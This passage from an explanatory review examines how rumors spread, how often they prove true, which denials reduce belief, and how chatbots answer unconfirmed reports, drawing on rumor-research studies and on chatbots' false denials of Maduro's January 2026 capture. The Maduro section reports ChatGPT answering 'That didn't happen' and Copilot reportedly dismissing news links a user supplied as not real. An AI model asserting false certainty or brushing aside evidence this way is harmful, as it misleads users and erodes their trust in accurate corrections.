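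There is evidence for each step of this route. The experiments above show that models drop hedges, and Guerra and colleagues found that chatbots will repeat a claim from a single web page. The rabies hoax about President Trump, which reached DuckDuckGo's AI through an apparently AI-run news site, followed nearly the whole route. But the original Reddit posts presented inventions as fact, so they expressed no doubt for a model to remove. It is still a conjecture that hedged rumors are often stated with more certainty after passing from one chatbot to the web and on to another.

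Before chatbots existed, news organizations often followed up on one another's unverified reports, according to a study described in Columbia Journalism Review. The study examined more than 1,500 articles about over 100 online rumors from the second half of 2014. Models could spread such reports faster and make them harder to trace, because they can reword them quickly and easily.

*When Generated Information Returns* (2026) uses a simulation to separate the effect of reusing model-written articles from the effect of having many false sources. In each of five rounds, two groups of two AI writers produce articles from a mixture of true and false accounts. From the third round on, writers in one group also read the two articles their group has just produced, while writers in the other get original material instead, with three false accounts for every true one. If errors last longer in the first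 group, the reuse of articles is responsible. But false accounts outnumber true ones from the start, so the simulation resembles a falsehood that has already spread widely more than the first hours of a rumor, when there may be only one hedged post.

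## What should a model say while the facts are unknown?

A model that can't tell whether a rumor is true should say so, then explain what evidence exists so far, who is making the claim and what would settle it. It shouldn't call every unconfirmed report false, because many rumors prove true.

### How often rumors prove true

DiFonzo and Bordia asked employees and public relations professionals about workplace rumors they had come across. RIT, the university where DiFonzo taught, summarized the result as "most workplace rumors are 95 percent accurate". The figure seems to describe how closely a typical rumor matched the facts, not the share of rumors that were true. It also depends on people's memories, and a rumor about layoffs is easier to remember if the layoffs happened.

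Zubiaga, Liakata and colleagues (2015), in *Analysing How People Orient to and Spread Rumours in Social Media*, relied less on memory. Journalists on the team followed nine news stories on Twitter in 2014 and 2015, identified rumors and later recorded how they turned out. Of the 330 discussion threads studied closely, 159 concerned rumors that proved true, 68 concerned false ones, and 103 concerned rumors that remained unverified. Among the threads about settled rumors, 70 percent concerned true ones. However, the threads covered only 140 separate rumors, so a popular rumor could count several times.

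True rumors were also settled faster, in a median of about two hours, compared with more than 14 for false ones. A rumor therefore becomes less likely to be true the longer it stays open. Suppose that 70 of 100 rumors will prove true and 30 false. If 14 hours later someone has confirmed nine tenths of the true ones but disproved only half of the false ones, 7 true and 15 false rumors remain. The chance that any one of them is true has fallen from 70 percent to about 32. (The nine tenths is a guess. Zubiaga and colleagues report that the "vast majority" of true rumors took less than five hours, and they could time only the rumors for which the journalists found a deciding tweet.)

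Rumors about disease outbreaks were true less often. During the 2004 bird flu outbreak, the World Health Organization's Western Pacific office looked for rumors of new cases and checked each one. Samaan, Patel and colleagues (2005) report in *Rumor Surveillance and Avian Influenza H5N1* that 9 of the 40 rumors (22.5 percent) were true.

Part of the difference comes from how researchers collect rumors, but people's ability to check them matters too. DiFonzo's encyclopedia entry *Rumors* describes a Second World War study of soldiers who could ask their officers whether a rumor was false. Their rumors were highly accurate, whereas rumors after natural disasters tend to be wrong. Accuracy also depends on whether people want the facts. Bordia and DiFonzo argue in *Rumors during organizational change* that employees whose jobs are at stake want the truth even when it is unpleasant, and that rumors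 are less accurate when people spread them to please a listener or to feel better about themselves. In a prison study that the entry cites, inmates discussed who was informing on them until they reached a consensus, then demanded that everyone accept it.

A model should give more credence to a rumor of layoffs from an office with a good grapevine than to one about looting after an earthquake. The number of people who endorse a rumor is weak evidence that it is true. Zubiaga and colleagues found that Twitter users tended to support unverified rumors whether or not they later proved true. News organizations usually sounded certain and gave evidence, but their posts often started false rumors as well.

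### When chatbots deny real events

Before a rumor is confirmed or disproved, a model can repeat a false rumor or deny a true one. Audits built from disproved claims catch only the first error. A model publicly made the second on January 3, 2026, when it denied that American forces had captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro.

That morning, Wired asked several chatbots why the United States had invaded Venezuela and captured Maduro. According to Slashdot's *The US Invaded Venezuela and Captured Nicolás Maduro*, which quotes the article, Wired tested the free, default versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini a little before 9 a.m. Eastern time. The question correctly assumed that Maduro had been captured.

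Wired's *The US Invaded Venezuela and Captured Nicolás Maduro. ChatGPT Disagrees* reports that ChatGPT replied, "That didn't happen," and suggested that the user had probably mixed up real events that people describe misleadingly online. Claude also first answered that the capture hadn't happened as of its knowledge cutoff in January 2025, but it then searched the web, listed ten news sources and summarized the morning's events. The search service Perplexity told Wired that such sensational claims probably came from misinformation.

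Neither chatbot's training gave it a reason to deny the raid. The ChatGPT version that Wired used had a knowledge cutoff of September 2024, so its training data would contain no report of a raid in January 2026 whether or not one took place, and the lack of a report should not have made a raid seem any less likely. Without a search, it could correctly have said only that its information ended in 2024 and that it couldn't tell whether the raid had happened.

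A search that finds nothing can be evidence against a rumor, depending on how likely it is that reports would have appeared by then if the rumor were true. If American forces had captured a president, news sites would report it within hours, so finding no reports several hours later would count heavily against the claim. But finding nothing about a crack in Tarnley Dam an hour after the first post would count for little, because reporters would hardly have had time to write about it.

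Wired treated the wrong answers as expected behavior for models with a knowledge cutoff. CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (2026), by the Tow Center for Digital Journalism, disagrees. When the center put the same question to ChatGPT two days later, the chatbot searched and answered correctly. OpenAI probably hadn't retrained the model in that time, so the center blames the software that controls when the chatbot searches. Searching costs money and takes time, and companies don't disclose how their systems choose when to do it. Perplexity told Wired that its system had flagged the question as "likely fraud" and so gave it less computing power.

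One retest on a later day isn't a controlled comparison, since far more pages about the raid existed by then. But Claude had ten sources on the first morning, so there was already plenty to find. The center also seems right to complain that when a chatbot calls a true report misinformation, the user may conclude that somebody has been manipulating them.

Some denials may last much longer. In a May 2026 post on a Microsoft support forum, *CoPilot giving repeated false information about US capture of Maduro*, Coleman (2026) complained that Copilot still called the capture fake news. By his account, he gave it links and copies of news stories, and it responded that the sites weren't real. This is only one user's report, but it describes a model favoring its old information over the new pages it was given.

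False material about the raid also circulated. The European Broadcasting Union's fact check *Photos of Nicolás Maduro's capture by U.S. forces are AI-generated* found that viral pictures of Maduro under guard at an airfield were fakes, some of them made with Google's AI tools. A good reply that day would have confirmed the capture and said the photographs were fake.

### Scoring four replies

Suppose that a rumor has a 30 percent chance of being true. A model could assert it, deny it, give the probability or decline to answer. One way to compare these replies is to treat each as a forecast and penalize it by the square of its error. If the reply gives the rumor a probability q, the penalty is (1 − q)² when the rumor proves true and q² when it proves false. On average, that comes to

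0.3(1 − q)² + 0.7q² = 0.21 + (q − 0.3)².

The last term is zero when q = 0.3, so the model does best by giving the actual probability. The table treats declining as a forecast of 50 percent.

| Reply | Penalty if true | Penalty if false | Expected penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assert the rumor | 0 | 1 | 0.70 |
| Deny it | 1 | 0 | 0.30 |
| Say "30 percent" | 0.49 | 0.09 | 0.21 |
| Decline | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

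Seven in ten rumors prove false, and denying the rumor gets a perfect score in those cases. An audit of disproved claims includes only those cases, so it overrates denial. When all rumors are counted, even declining to answer scores better than denying.

Counting a refusal as 50 percent is a convention, though. A user who gets no answer keeps whatever belief they already had. If they were 80 percent sure of the rumor, their expected penalty stays at 0.21 + 0.5², or 0.46. If the model answered "30 percent" and they accepted that estimate, the penalty would fall to 0.21.

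That benefit depends on the model's probability being accurate. If 60 percent of rumors of this kind prove true, a model that gives a probability of 30 percent has an expected penalty of 0.33, which is worse than declining. The share of rumors that proved true ranges from 22.5 to 70 percent in the studies above, so a model that applies the rate from one setting to another can easily be wrong by that much.

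### Harm and missed warnings

Squared error measures only how far a forecast was from the outcome, regardless of who is harmed by the mistake. In October 2014 a Twitter user posted that the AC Milan footballer Michael Essien had Ebola, which Essien denied. Zubiaga and colleagues classed 69 percent of the retweets as spreading inaccurate posts and the rest as spreading unverified ones. A model that gave such a rumor a 30 percent chance would be scored the same way as one that gave a 30 percent chance of rain. But it would also be linking a real person to a frightening disease, and the next person to retell the story might leave out the number.

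When a rumor is about a named person, a model has good reason to say that it has found no reliable source, without giving a percentage chance that the rumor is true. It should also avoid bringing up the rumor when the user asked about something else.

The score also ignores the harm of missing a warning. Suppose that leaving home for a night does a family 1 unit of harm and staying below a dam that bursts does 100. If the chance of a burst is 30 percent, staying has an expected harm of 30 units. Leaving is better whenever the chance is above 1 percent, so the family should leave even though the rumor is probably false.

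In a 2008 column titled *Rumors*, the risk communication consultant Peter Sandman writes that cautious newspaper publishers in colonial America printed reports they couldn't check under the headline "Important If True". The right precaution depends on the danger. People who hear that their building is on fire should probably get out and call the fire department, while people who hear that several colleagues have the same rare cancer should probably look into it first. Most of the 2004 bird flu rumors were false, but checking all 40 led health officials to nine real outbreaks.

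### What developers ask of their models

The Model Spec is OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced a revision on October 29, 2026, organized around five values. One is honesty and transparency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) explains as being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about. By that standard, ChatGPT should not have answered "That didn't happen" when asked about a date after its training data ended.

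OpenAI's revision of its Model Spec removed much of the detailed style guidance and left more to the model's judgment. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the old and new versions and found them similar in philosophy and practice. His main new criticism is that many of the added examples have obvious answers, so a model doesn't learn from them what to do in difficult cases. An unresolved rumor is often a difficult case, because a model that is honest about its uncertainty must still decide how much of the rumor to repeat.

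Earlier versions of OpenAI's Model Spec ranked their instructions. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* lists "Express uncertainty" as a guideline, and OpenAI (2025) explained that context alone can override guidelines. For example, a request to talk like a realistic pirate overrides the guideline against swearing. A request for a punchy post about a rumor might likewise seem to permit leaving out the doubt. "Do not lie" ranked higher, as a default that a user could override only explicitly, but a model can drop a hedge without classifying the result as a lie.

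When NPR reported its propaganda test in 2026, OpenAI cited a passage in its Spec telling models to "focus on evidence-based information from reliable sources". This guidance helps once such sources exist, but a model also needs to know what to do in the first hours of a rumor, when there may be none.

Anthropic also guides Claude with written principles, which it calls a constitution. Its spokesperson Michael Aciman told NPR that Claude is designed "to note when claims are disputed" or when sources may conflict. In NPR's test, government-aligned sources appeared more often in Claude's replies when it failed to debunk a false story than when it succeeded. This suggests that Claude didn't always discount such sources enough.

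Published rules describe what a company wants, which may differ from what its models do. 凤凰网's *OpenAI重构AI模型指南* (2026), a Chinese report that cites Reuters, says OpenAI has stated that its current models don't yet fully reflect the revised Spec. According to Maginative's *7 Key Takeaways from OpenAI’s New Model Spec Update*, OpenAI had begun testing compliance with an earlier version through written scenarios and a pilot study with more than 1,000 users. The early results showed improvement, but a score for the whole Spec can't show how a model handles unverified claims.

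The experiments on presuppositions and on conflicting sources come closer to testing how models respond while the facts are unknown. In both, models often took a side when they should have withheld judgment, although neither used live rumors.

### For and against non-answers

Chatbots had almost stopped giving non-answers by August 2025, according to NewsGuard's audits, and research on people gives some reason to welcome that. In an experiment described in DiFonzo's encyclopedia entry, people heard negative rumors about a food manufacturer. Those who also received a "no comment" statement were as uncertain and suspicious as those who heard only the rumor.

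Part of that result may not apply to chatbots. A manufacturer knows what is in its food, so its silence looks like concealment, whereas a chatbot usually has no inside knowledge to hide unless the rumor is about its maker. But a bare refusal still leaves the user as uncertain as before.

Sandman adds that people who refuse to discuss an unconfirmed rumor lose their influence over how others respond to it. A chatbot that replies only "I can't verify that" to someone living below Tarnley Dam does not help them decide whether to leave.

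There are also good arguments for holding back. *Rumors on the agenda*, a research review, calls "watchful waiting" a successful way to manage rumors. Sandman accepts a short silence if the answer will arrive within minutes or a few hours, and he acknowledges that anyone who comments on an unconfirmed rumor helps to spread it. A chatbot does less to spread a rumor when it is replying to someone who has already heard it.

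A non-answer also avoids a false denial, which Sandman calls "disastrous". In Entrepreneur's *Anatomy of a Rumor*, DiFonzo warns companies that if they deny something true, people will find out, and they will lose all power to rebut later rumors. If a chatbot wrongly denied a president's capture, its users may be harder to persuade when it correctly rejects the fake photographs later that day.

These arguments for caution support withholding a verdict, but a model can still share information. Sandman suggests that officials acknowledge the rumor, tell people what they have learned so far, explain how they are trying to learn more and recommend what to do in the meantime. He also suggests that they say which way the evidence leans, as long as they make clear that they may be wrong. Many communication professionals reject this last suggestion as speculation. But a rumor that is probably true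 calls for different precautions than one that is probably false, and a user who isn't told which is more likely has to guess.

Chatbots can already tell users who is making a claim and what evidence is missing. When NPR's researchers asked how many people had signed an online petition calling for Taiwan's president to resign, ChatGPT answered that the reported numbers seemed to come from Chinese state media and affiliated accounts, with no public audit to confirm them.

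### A reply about Tarnley Dam

Suppose that a user who lives near Tarnley Dam asks at 11 a.m., before the operator has commented, whether the dam is cracking. A model with web search could reply:

> Nobody has confirmed that Tarnley Dam is cracking, but I can't rule it out. The claim comes from a post at about 9 a.m. with a photograph of brown water below the dam. Six websites have repeated it, all relying on that photograph, which doesn't show a crack. Workers repaired an earlier crack in 2019. I found no statement from the dam's operator or the emergency services. Inspecting the wall would settle the question. If you live below the dam, call the local emergency office now and plan a route to higher ground. Leave at once if officials tell you to or you see the water rising quickly. Otherwise, check the operator's website and local news again at noon.

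The reply is accurate whether or not the dam is cracking. It gives no percentage because there is no good count of how often rumors about cracking dams prove true, and a figure taken from rumors on Twitter or about bird flu would look more precise than it is. The advice to call holds even if the rumor is unlikely, because calling takes little effort and people could die if a real warning is missed.

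The model should say when to check again because a chatbot may not alert the user when the news changes. An hour is a reasonable wait, since true rumors on Twitter typically took about two hours to settle. At 1 p.m. the model should add the operator's denial and say that the operator gave no evidence for it. By 6 p.m. the model can give the inspectors' findings instead.

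## Which denials reduce people's belief in a rumor?

A denial usually makes people believe a rumor less. It works best when it comes from a source they consider honest and explains what really happened. But it seldom undoes all of the rumor's effect, and its own effect tends to fade. Presenting the facts before the rumor works about as well as presenting them afterward.

To measure a denial's effect, researchers need three groups: people who never heard the rumor, people who heard only the rumor, and people who heard the rumor and then the denial. Suppose these groups' average belief that Tarnley Dam is cracking is 2, 6 and 4 on a scale from 0 to 10. The rumor raised belief by 4 points and the denial removed 2 of them, leaving 2 points of continued influence. If the people who heard the denial had averaged 7, the denial would have backfired. If their average rose from 4 to 5 over the next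 week, the denial would have lost some of its effect without backfiring.

### Honest sources and unlikely ones

Bordia, DiFonzo and Schulz (2000), in *Source characteristics in denying rumors of organizational closure*, tested denials of a rumor that an organization would close. The denials reduced belief and anxiety more when people saw the source as honest. The source's knowledge and status, which the researchers combined into one measure, had no overall effect on belief or anxiety. But belief fell most when the source seemed honest and had knowledge and status. Employees may accept that a chief executive knows whether their plant will close but doubt that the executive would tell them the truth.

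Probability theory also suggests that honesty should matter. A denial is evidence against a rumor only if the speaker would be less likely to issue it if the rumor were true:

odds after the denial = odds before × (chance of a denial if the rumor is true) / (chance of a denial if it is false).

Suppose a rumor has a 30 percent chance of being true. If a company's spokesperson denies 95 percent of false rumors and 60 percent of true ones, a denial lowers that probability only to about 21 percent. If another spokesperson, who may know the facts equally well, denies the same share of false rumors but just 5 percent of true ones, a denial lowers it to about 2 percent.

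By the same reasoning, a denial should be more convincing when it goes against the speaker's interests. Berinsky (2015), in *Rumors and Health Care Reform*, tested this with a 2009 rumor that President Obama's health care reform would create "death panels" to decide who deserved treatment. Elderly patients would supposedly have to discuss options such as euthanasia with officials. The plan actually would have paid doctors to counsel patients about end-of-life care.

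In May 2010, Berinsky showed about 1,600 Americans different news stories containing the rumor. Some stories also included a correction from two nonpartisan groups, the American Medical Association and AARP, which represents older people. Others added a further quotation rejecting the rumor, from either a Republican senator, John Isakson, or a Democratic congressman, Earl Blumenauer. Some participants read no story.

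Among people who read no story, 50 percent rejected the euthanasia claim. Reading the rumor alone lowered that share by 5 points, which could be chance. Adding a correction raised it by about 10 points over the rumor alone, mainly because fewer people answered "not sure". Rejection reached 58 percent with the Republican senator version, but the three corrections did not differ significantly from one another.

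Among the 876 people who passed two attention checks, the Republican correction worked best overall and among supporters of each party, but its advantage over the Democratic correction could be due to chance. Berinsky later confirmed that people found the two quotations equally strong, so any difference is less likely to come from the wording. The evidence that corrections from unlikely sources work better is therefore promising but not firm.

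Such sources are also hard to find. Berinsky examined 52 evening television news stories that mentioned death panels between 2009 and 2012, and only 10 percent included a correction from a Republican.

### The fear that denials backfire

For decades, many researchers thought that a denial might be useless or even harmful. In *Using information processing theory to design marketing strategies*, Tybout, Calder and Sternthal (1981) studied a rumor that McDonald's put worm meat in its hamburgers. Directly refuting the rumor didn't counteract its effect, but two indirect strategies did. One linked worms to a sauce at a French restaurant. The other asked people about ordinary features of McDonald's, which led them to think about things other than worms.

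That experiment measured people's opinion of McDonald's, which can fall even if nobody believes the rumor. Someone who is sure that a hamburger contains only beef may still think of worms while eating it. The result matters to restaurants, but it doesn't show that refuting a rumor fails to change belief. An ineffective denial is also different from a backfire, in which the denial leaves people believing the rumor more.

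By the early 2000s, researchers were treating backfire as a common problem. *The boomerang effect of rumour denials*, a University of Queensland description of a project that ran from 2002 to 2004, stated that a simple denial could often increase belief in a rumor. One popular explanation was that people might defend a belief tied to their politics by arguing against the correction. Berinsky cites an experiment by the political scientists Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler in which conservatives became more likely to believe that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction after reading that it did not. The other popular explanation was that a denial might strengthen the rumor through the illusory truth effect, in which repeating a claim makes it more familiar and so more believable.

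The best-known evidence for the familiarity explanation came from an experiment with a US government flyer that listed myths and facts about the flu vaccine. People tested right after reading the flyer could tell the myths from the facts almost perfectly. Those tested 30 minutes later mistook myths for facts more often than they mistook facts for myths, and they were also less willing to get a flu shot. But the experiment is hard to evaluate because the researchers never published it in full, as Swire-Thompson, Cook and colleagues (2021) point out in *Correction format has a limited role when debunking misinformation*.

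Berinsky tested the effect of familiarity directly in a second experiment, with 1,000 people. Some of those who read about death panels then reread the rumor in a task that asked them to identify who had made certain remarks, including one about the government deciding when to "pull the plug on Grandma". Among people who had seen no correction, the extra repetition seemed to reduce rejection of the rumor, though the result fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.06). Among those who had seen a correction, it made no detectable difference (p = 0.72). Berinsky's summary that "merely repeating a rumor increases its power" is stronger than these results support.

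The same experiment also suggests that a correction doesn't need to avoid mentioning the rumor. People who read the rumor with Senator Isakson's correction rejected the rumor at least as often as people who read only the correction.

Later attempts to find a general backfire effect have mostly failed. In *Correcting Vaccine Misinformation*, Ecker, Sharkey and Swire-Thompson tried and failed to reproduce backfires caused by familiarity or fear. The psychologist Stephan Lewandowsky had co-written a handbook that warned about backfires caused by familiarity. On his site, Shaping Tomorrow's World, he reported that two studies by his team had found no such backfires, although he thought it was too early to drop the warning altogether.

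In *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, a review for the American Psychological Association, van der Linden, Albarracín and colleagues (2025) concluded that it is fairly rare for corrections to backfire. They still advise against repeating a falsehood except to correct it. When a correction has to mention the falsehood, they recommend stating it briefly and making the correction more prominent.

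### Why another explanation helps

In 1988, the psychologists Wilkes and Leatherbarrow demonstrated continued influence with a story about a warehouse fire, which people read one piece at a time. In simplified form, readers first learn that flammable chemicals were stored carelessly in the warehouse, and then that there were none. They correctly answer that the warehouse contained no such chemicals when asked about them, but may still blame the chemicals when asked what caused the fire.

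These readers have changed one fact but kept the conclusion they drew from it. If they gave up the chemicals as the cause, they would have no explanation for the fire. In 1994, Johnson and Seifert found that a different cause, arson, could replace the chemicals. Van der Linden and colleagues give two reasons for continued influence: people may fail to fit the correction into their understanding of the event, or fail to remember it when they need it.

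Nyhan and Reifler (2015), in *Displacing misinformation about events*, applied this idea to political rumor. They showed 1,000 Americans short news reports about Don Swensen, an invented Alaska state senator who had suddenly resigned. One group learned only that he had resigned. The others also read reports suggesting that he had left because of a bribery investigation. Some of them then read a denial, backed by a letter from prosecutors stating that he was not under investigation. Others read the denial, the letter and a report that he had become president of a university and had been unable to announce it earlier.

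The table compares each group with the people who read only about the resignation. Participants used a six-point scale to rate Swensen and a five-point scale to rate how likely it was that he had taken bribes or broken the law.

| What people read about the resignation | Opinion of Swensen | Belief that he broke the law |
|---|---|---|
| Bribery rumor | −0.58 | +0.78 |
| Bribery rumor and denial | −0.39 | +0.55 |
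| Bribery rumor, denial and new job | +0.08 | +0.06 |

The denial removed about 30 percent of the rumor's effect on belief that he had broken the law (0.23 of 0.78 points). Adding the new job as an explanation raised this to about 92 percent. When Nyhan and Reifler weighted the answers to represent the American population, the figures were about 22 and 76 percent. The explanation therefore fairly clearly helped, though exactly how much is uncertain.

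People's opinion of Swensen may have improved partly because a university presidency is an honor, but this is less likely to explain why fewer people thought he had broken the law. Even people who read about the new job still thought, on average, that it was "somewhat likely" he had resigned over a bribery investigation. FORRT's *Displacing Misinformation about Events*, an entry in a catalog of replications, lists a 2026 repeat of the experiment with new data but records no outcome.

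This experiment is closer to a real rumor than most tests of corrections are, because nothing in the reports conclusively disproves the bribery claim. It also suggests why "the dam is safe" may not reassure people who have seen a photograph of brown water. The denial doesn't explain why the water is brown. If the operator adds that workers have been flushing a drain, people have an explanation that doesn't involve a crack in the dam.

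An alternative explanation isn't always available in time. Nyhan and Reifler recommend that news organizations be especially careful about reporting unverified claims in such cases, because the damage can last. They give the example of Ted Stevens, an Alaskan senator who lost his seat in 2008 after a criminal conviction. After the election, a court overturned the conviction because of misconduct by the prosecutors.

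### Reasons and tone

A denial that gives reasons generally works better than a bare one. Van der Linden and colleagues found that debunking is most effective when it explains in detail why a claim is wrong. Detail may also help the effect last. In *The Role of Familiarity in Correcting Inaccurate Information*, Swire and colleagues gave younger and older adults explanations of different lengths, and the more detailed ones changed beliefs for longer. People over 65 were less likely than younger people to keep disbelieving the myths.

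Bordia, DiFonzo and colleagues (*Rumors Denials as Persuasive Messages*, 2005) tested denials of a rumor about an e-mail virus in three laboratory simulations. They found some evidence that strong arguments and a calming tone reduce belief in the rumor and anxiety. The wording of the denial and the credibility of its source mattered for people who considered the subject personally relevant.

The researchers based these experiments on the elaboration likelihood model, a theory of persuasion. According to the model, people who care about a subject examine the arguments, while people who don't rely on shortcuts such as the speaker's reputation. The result for arguments fits the model well, but the result for credibility fits less well, because the model's simplest version predicts that reputation matters most to people who care little about the subject. Perhaps people who felt safe from the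 virus paid little attention to any part of the denial.

Van der Linden and colleagues cite a study in which it made no difference whether a correction was rude, supportive or neutral. The study did not test whether calming readers helps, and a polite message about a computer virus could still leave them frightened for their files. Calming language is appropriate only when people really are safe.

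### Facts first or rumor first

Communication guides have offered conflicting advice about how to order a correction. Putting the myth first lets readers notice the conflict when they reach the facts, and it leaves the facts freshest in their memory. Putting the facts first makes readers more careful when they reach the myth. Leaving the myth out avoids making it more familiar.

Swire-Thompson and colleagues compared these formats in four experiments. For example, a myth-first correction began with the claim that alcohol promotes sleep, labeled it a myth, and explained that drinking before bed disrupts sleep and wakes people repeatedly. The fact-first version began with the explanation. The fact-only version stated that alcohol harms sleep and explained why, without presenting the myth.

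In the first experiment, 588 Americans read an article that cast doubt on climate science and then received one of the three corrections. On a five-point scale of accurate belief, the groups averaged between 3.50 and 3.64, with no significant difference. The formats differed on one question, which asked what percentage of climate scientists agree that humans are causing global warming. The correction had given the figure as 97 percent. People who saw the myth first answered 77 percent on average, while the other groups answered 88 or 89 percent. Because this difference appeared on only one question, it is weak evidence for putting facts first.

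The researchers then varied the order of videos in an online course about climate change. The 1,002 students who completed both surveys improved from 4.31 to 4.56 on a five-point scale, whichever order they saw. But they started near the top of the scale, so there was little room for one order to do better than another.

The remaining experiments used myths that people were more likely to believe, on subjects such as alcohol, the brain and hypnosis. Every format reduced belief compared with no correction. When 99 people answered immediately, the order of myth and fact made no significant difference. When 197 students answered one or three weeks later, the myth-first format did slightly better than the fact-first one. The fact-first format had done better in the climate experiment, which suggests that neither order is generally best.

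Another popular format is the "truth sandwich", which puts the false claim between two statements of fact. *The truth sandwich format does not enhance the correction of misinformation* (Swire-Thompson, Butler and Rapp, 2025) compared it with corrections that gave the false claim first and the facts afterwards. In two experiments with a total of 1,046 people, the sandwich worked no better.

Leaving true statements out of a series of corrections may matter more than the order within each correction. In the experiment with delayed tests, some students read corrections of three myths about a subject and no true statements about it. They later rated true statements about that subject as less believable than they did when they had read nothing about it. Swire-Thompson and colleagues suggest that the way they ran the test may have caused this. But if it also happens outside the laboratory, an agency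 that publishes only denials of rumors about a dam could make people doubt accurate reports about the dam.

### Warning people in advance

Prebunking is an attempt to protect people from a false claim before they encounter it. In its most common form, called inoculation, people first learn that somebody may try to mislead them. They then see a weakened version of the claim and a reason to reject it. Inoculation can target one claim or a general technique for misleading people, such as using frightening language in place of evidence.

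Van der Linden and colleagues report that inoculation helps people resist misinformation. They say the effect lasts at least a week, and has lasted three months or more with brief reminders. They also cite a review in which prebunking reduced belief in conspiracy theories more than later corrections did. Van der Linden and his coauthor Jon Roozenbeek did much of this research themselves. Most of the evidence comes from controlled experiments. In a field study on YouTube, short videos helped people recognize manipulation, but the researchers didn't measure whether those people shared fewer false claims.

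Inoculation may also make people slightly more suspicious of true news, especially when the news is ambiguous. A review of many experiments found that people still became better overall at telling true news from false. That is reassuring for ordinary news, but less so for rumors, which are ambiguous by definition. Someone who has learned to distrust every alarming post might ignore an accurate warning about a dam.

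Prebunking a specific rumor requires anticipating it, which organizations can sometimes do because they know in advance what will worry people. If the operator of Tarnley Dam announced the evening before that workers would flush a drain and turn the water brown, people would already have an explanation when they saw the photograph. The announcement would give them the news they would otherwise have to improvise, without needing to warn them about manipulation.

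### How long the effects last

Corrections often lose some of their effect as people forget them, or forget that the source was credible. About a week after his first experiment, Berinsky questioned 699 of the careful readers again. The share who rejected the rumor had fallen by about ten percentage points among those who had read the Republican correction, and the groups no longer differed significantly overall. A month after the second experiment, the corrections also no longer had a clear advantage over the rumor alone.

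The corrections of myths about alcohol and hypnosis lasted longer. Three weeks later, students still believed those myths less than uncorrected ones, although belief had risen since the first week. Van der Linden and colleagues cite another study in which debunking still had a partial effect after as long as two years.

The difference may depend on what people hear after the experiment. Politicians and news programs were still discussing death panels in 2010, whereas few were publicly arguing that alcohol helps people sleep. In national polls, 30 percent of Americans believed the death panel rumor in August 2009 and 33 percent in July 2010, despite many public denials. What people hear later can weaken the effect of a single correction, so Van der Linden and colleagues recommend repeating corrections through sources that people trust.

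### What happened to rumors on Facebook

A correction also has to be seen before it can affect anyone, and in experiments the researchers make sure that it is. Friggeri, Adamic and colleagues (2014), in *Rumor Cascades*, instead studied photos that people shared publicly on Facebook. When someone commented on a photo with a link to the fact-checking site Snopes, the researchers could identify the rumor and trace its spread. They collected 16,672 chains of sharing from July and August 2013, containing more than 62 million shares.

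People who had shared a false rumor were 4.4 times as likely to delete their post if it received a Snopes link. The study compared posts about the same rumor, so differences between rumors don't explain the result. But people who received links may have differed in other ways. For instance, they may have had more argumentative friends and deleted the post to end a quarrel. People may also delete a post while still believing the rumor.

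New shares of a false rumor dropped soon after someone commented on a post with a link, but only briefly. Of all shares made from these posts, 51.9 percent came after the first link. Friggeri and colleagues suggest that many people didn't read the comments before sharing, or saw the link and ignored it.

The links also reached very few copies. The researchers estimated that a share of a false rumor had about a 0.35 percent chance of receiving one, so even if everyone who got a link had deleted their post at once, more than 99 percent of the existing copies would have remained. One false rumor claimed that people could recognize a two-way mirror by checking for a gap between an object and its reflection. It drew 1,346 comments with Snopes links and was still shared more than 140,000 times.

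Facebook users also spread corrections of their own. In 2011, posts falsely warned that Facebook would soon charge its users unless they copied a message. Serious debunks were copied about 5,000 times. The three most popular parodies appeared in more than 8.6 million posts, compared with 12.7 million for the original rumor. One advised people to avoid the charge by dancing the Macarena naked on the dining room table. Nearly two thirds of those who shared the most popular parody had a friend who had posted the original.

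This shows that a joke can spread much further than an ordinary correction, but not that it persuades people who believed the rumor. Some believers may not have recognized it as a joke, and others may have felt mocked. A parody could also hide information that people need when the rumor is about a dam or a disease.

### When the denial is false

Most experiments on corrections, like audits of chatbots, use false claims, so the most persuasive denial counts as the best. But someone denying a true rumor can use the same methods. Readers of the reports about Senator Swensen could not check whether he had a new job, yet that explanation convinced many of them, and an invented one might have worked just as well.

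Governments have used such explanations. On May 1, 1960, the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane. American officials said it was a weather research plane that had probably strayed after its pilot reported trouble with his oxygen supply. The story came from an official source, included details and offered an innocent explanation for the flight. Within days, Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev revealed that the pilot was alive and in custody, and the United States had to admit the plane had been spying.

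The earlier example of the two spokespeople also gives a sense of how much harm a false denial can do, which DiFonzo warned companies about. Suppose people catch the more honest spokesperson in a lie and now assume that this spokesperson would deny 60 percent of true rumors instead of 5 percent. The next denial, even if honest, will lower a rumor's probability from 30 percent to only 21 percent, instead of to 2 percent.

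Organizations can reduce this risk by denying only what they have checked. At 1 p.m., before anyone has inspected the wall, the operator of Tarnley Dam doesn't know that the dam is safe. It can say that workers opened a drain that morning, that this turns the water brown, and that inspectors will examine the wall by evening. Those statements will still be true if the inspectors find a crack.

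## Do corrections from a chatbot reduce belief, and in what style?

A short conversation with a chatbot can reduce belief in a false claim by about a fifth, and most of that reduction seems to come from the evidence the chatbot supplies. But a chatbot that argues for a false claim can raise belief by about as much. Most of the experiments concern conspiracy theories, many of which fact-checkers have had years to refute, whereas a rumor may be only hours old.

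### Eight minutes with GPT-4 Turbo

In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) asked Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence for it. GPT-4 Turbo condensed each description into a single statement, and participants rated their belief in it from 0 ("definitely false") to 100 ("definitely true"). Some then spent about eight minutes exchanging three rounds of messages with the model. The researchers had given the model each person's reasons and told it to argue against the theory. Other participants discussed an unrelated topic with it. Everyone knew they were talking to an AI.

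In the first of two experiments, belief fell by 21 percent among people who discussed their theory and by 1 percent in the comparison group. In the second, the figures were 19 and 3 percent. Most people still believed their theory afterward, though less firmly. In the first experiment, only 27 percent of those who discussed their theory ended below the middle of the belief scale.

The researchers questioned people from the first experiment again after ten days and after two months, and found no significant return toward the old belief. The effect of correcting the death panel rumor faded much faster. Perhaps answering a person's own reasons has a more lasting effect than a general denial, but the two studies differ in too many other ways to show that.

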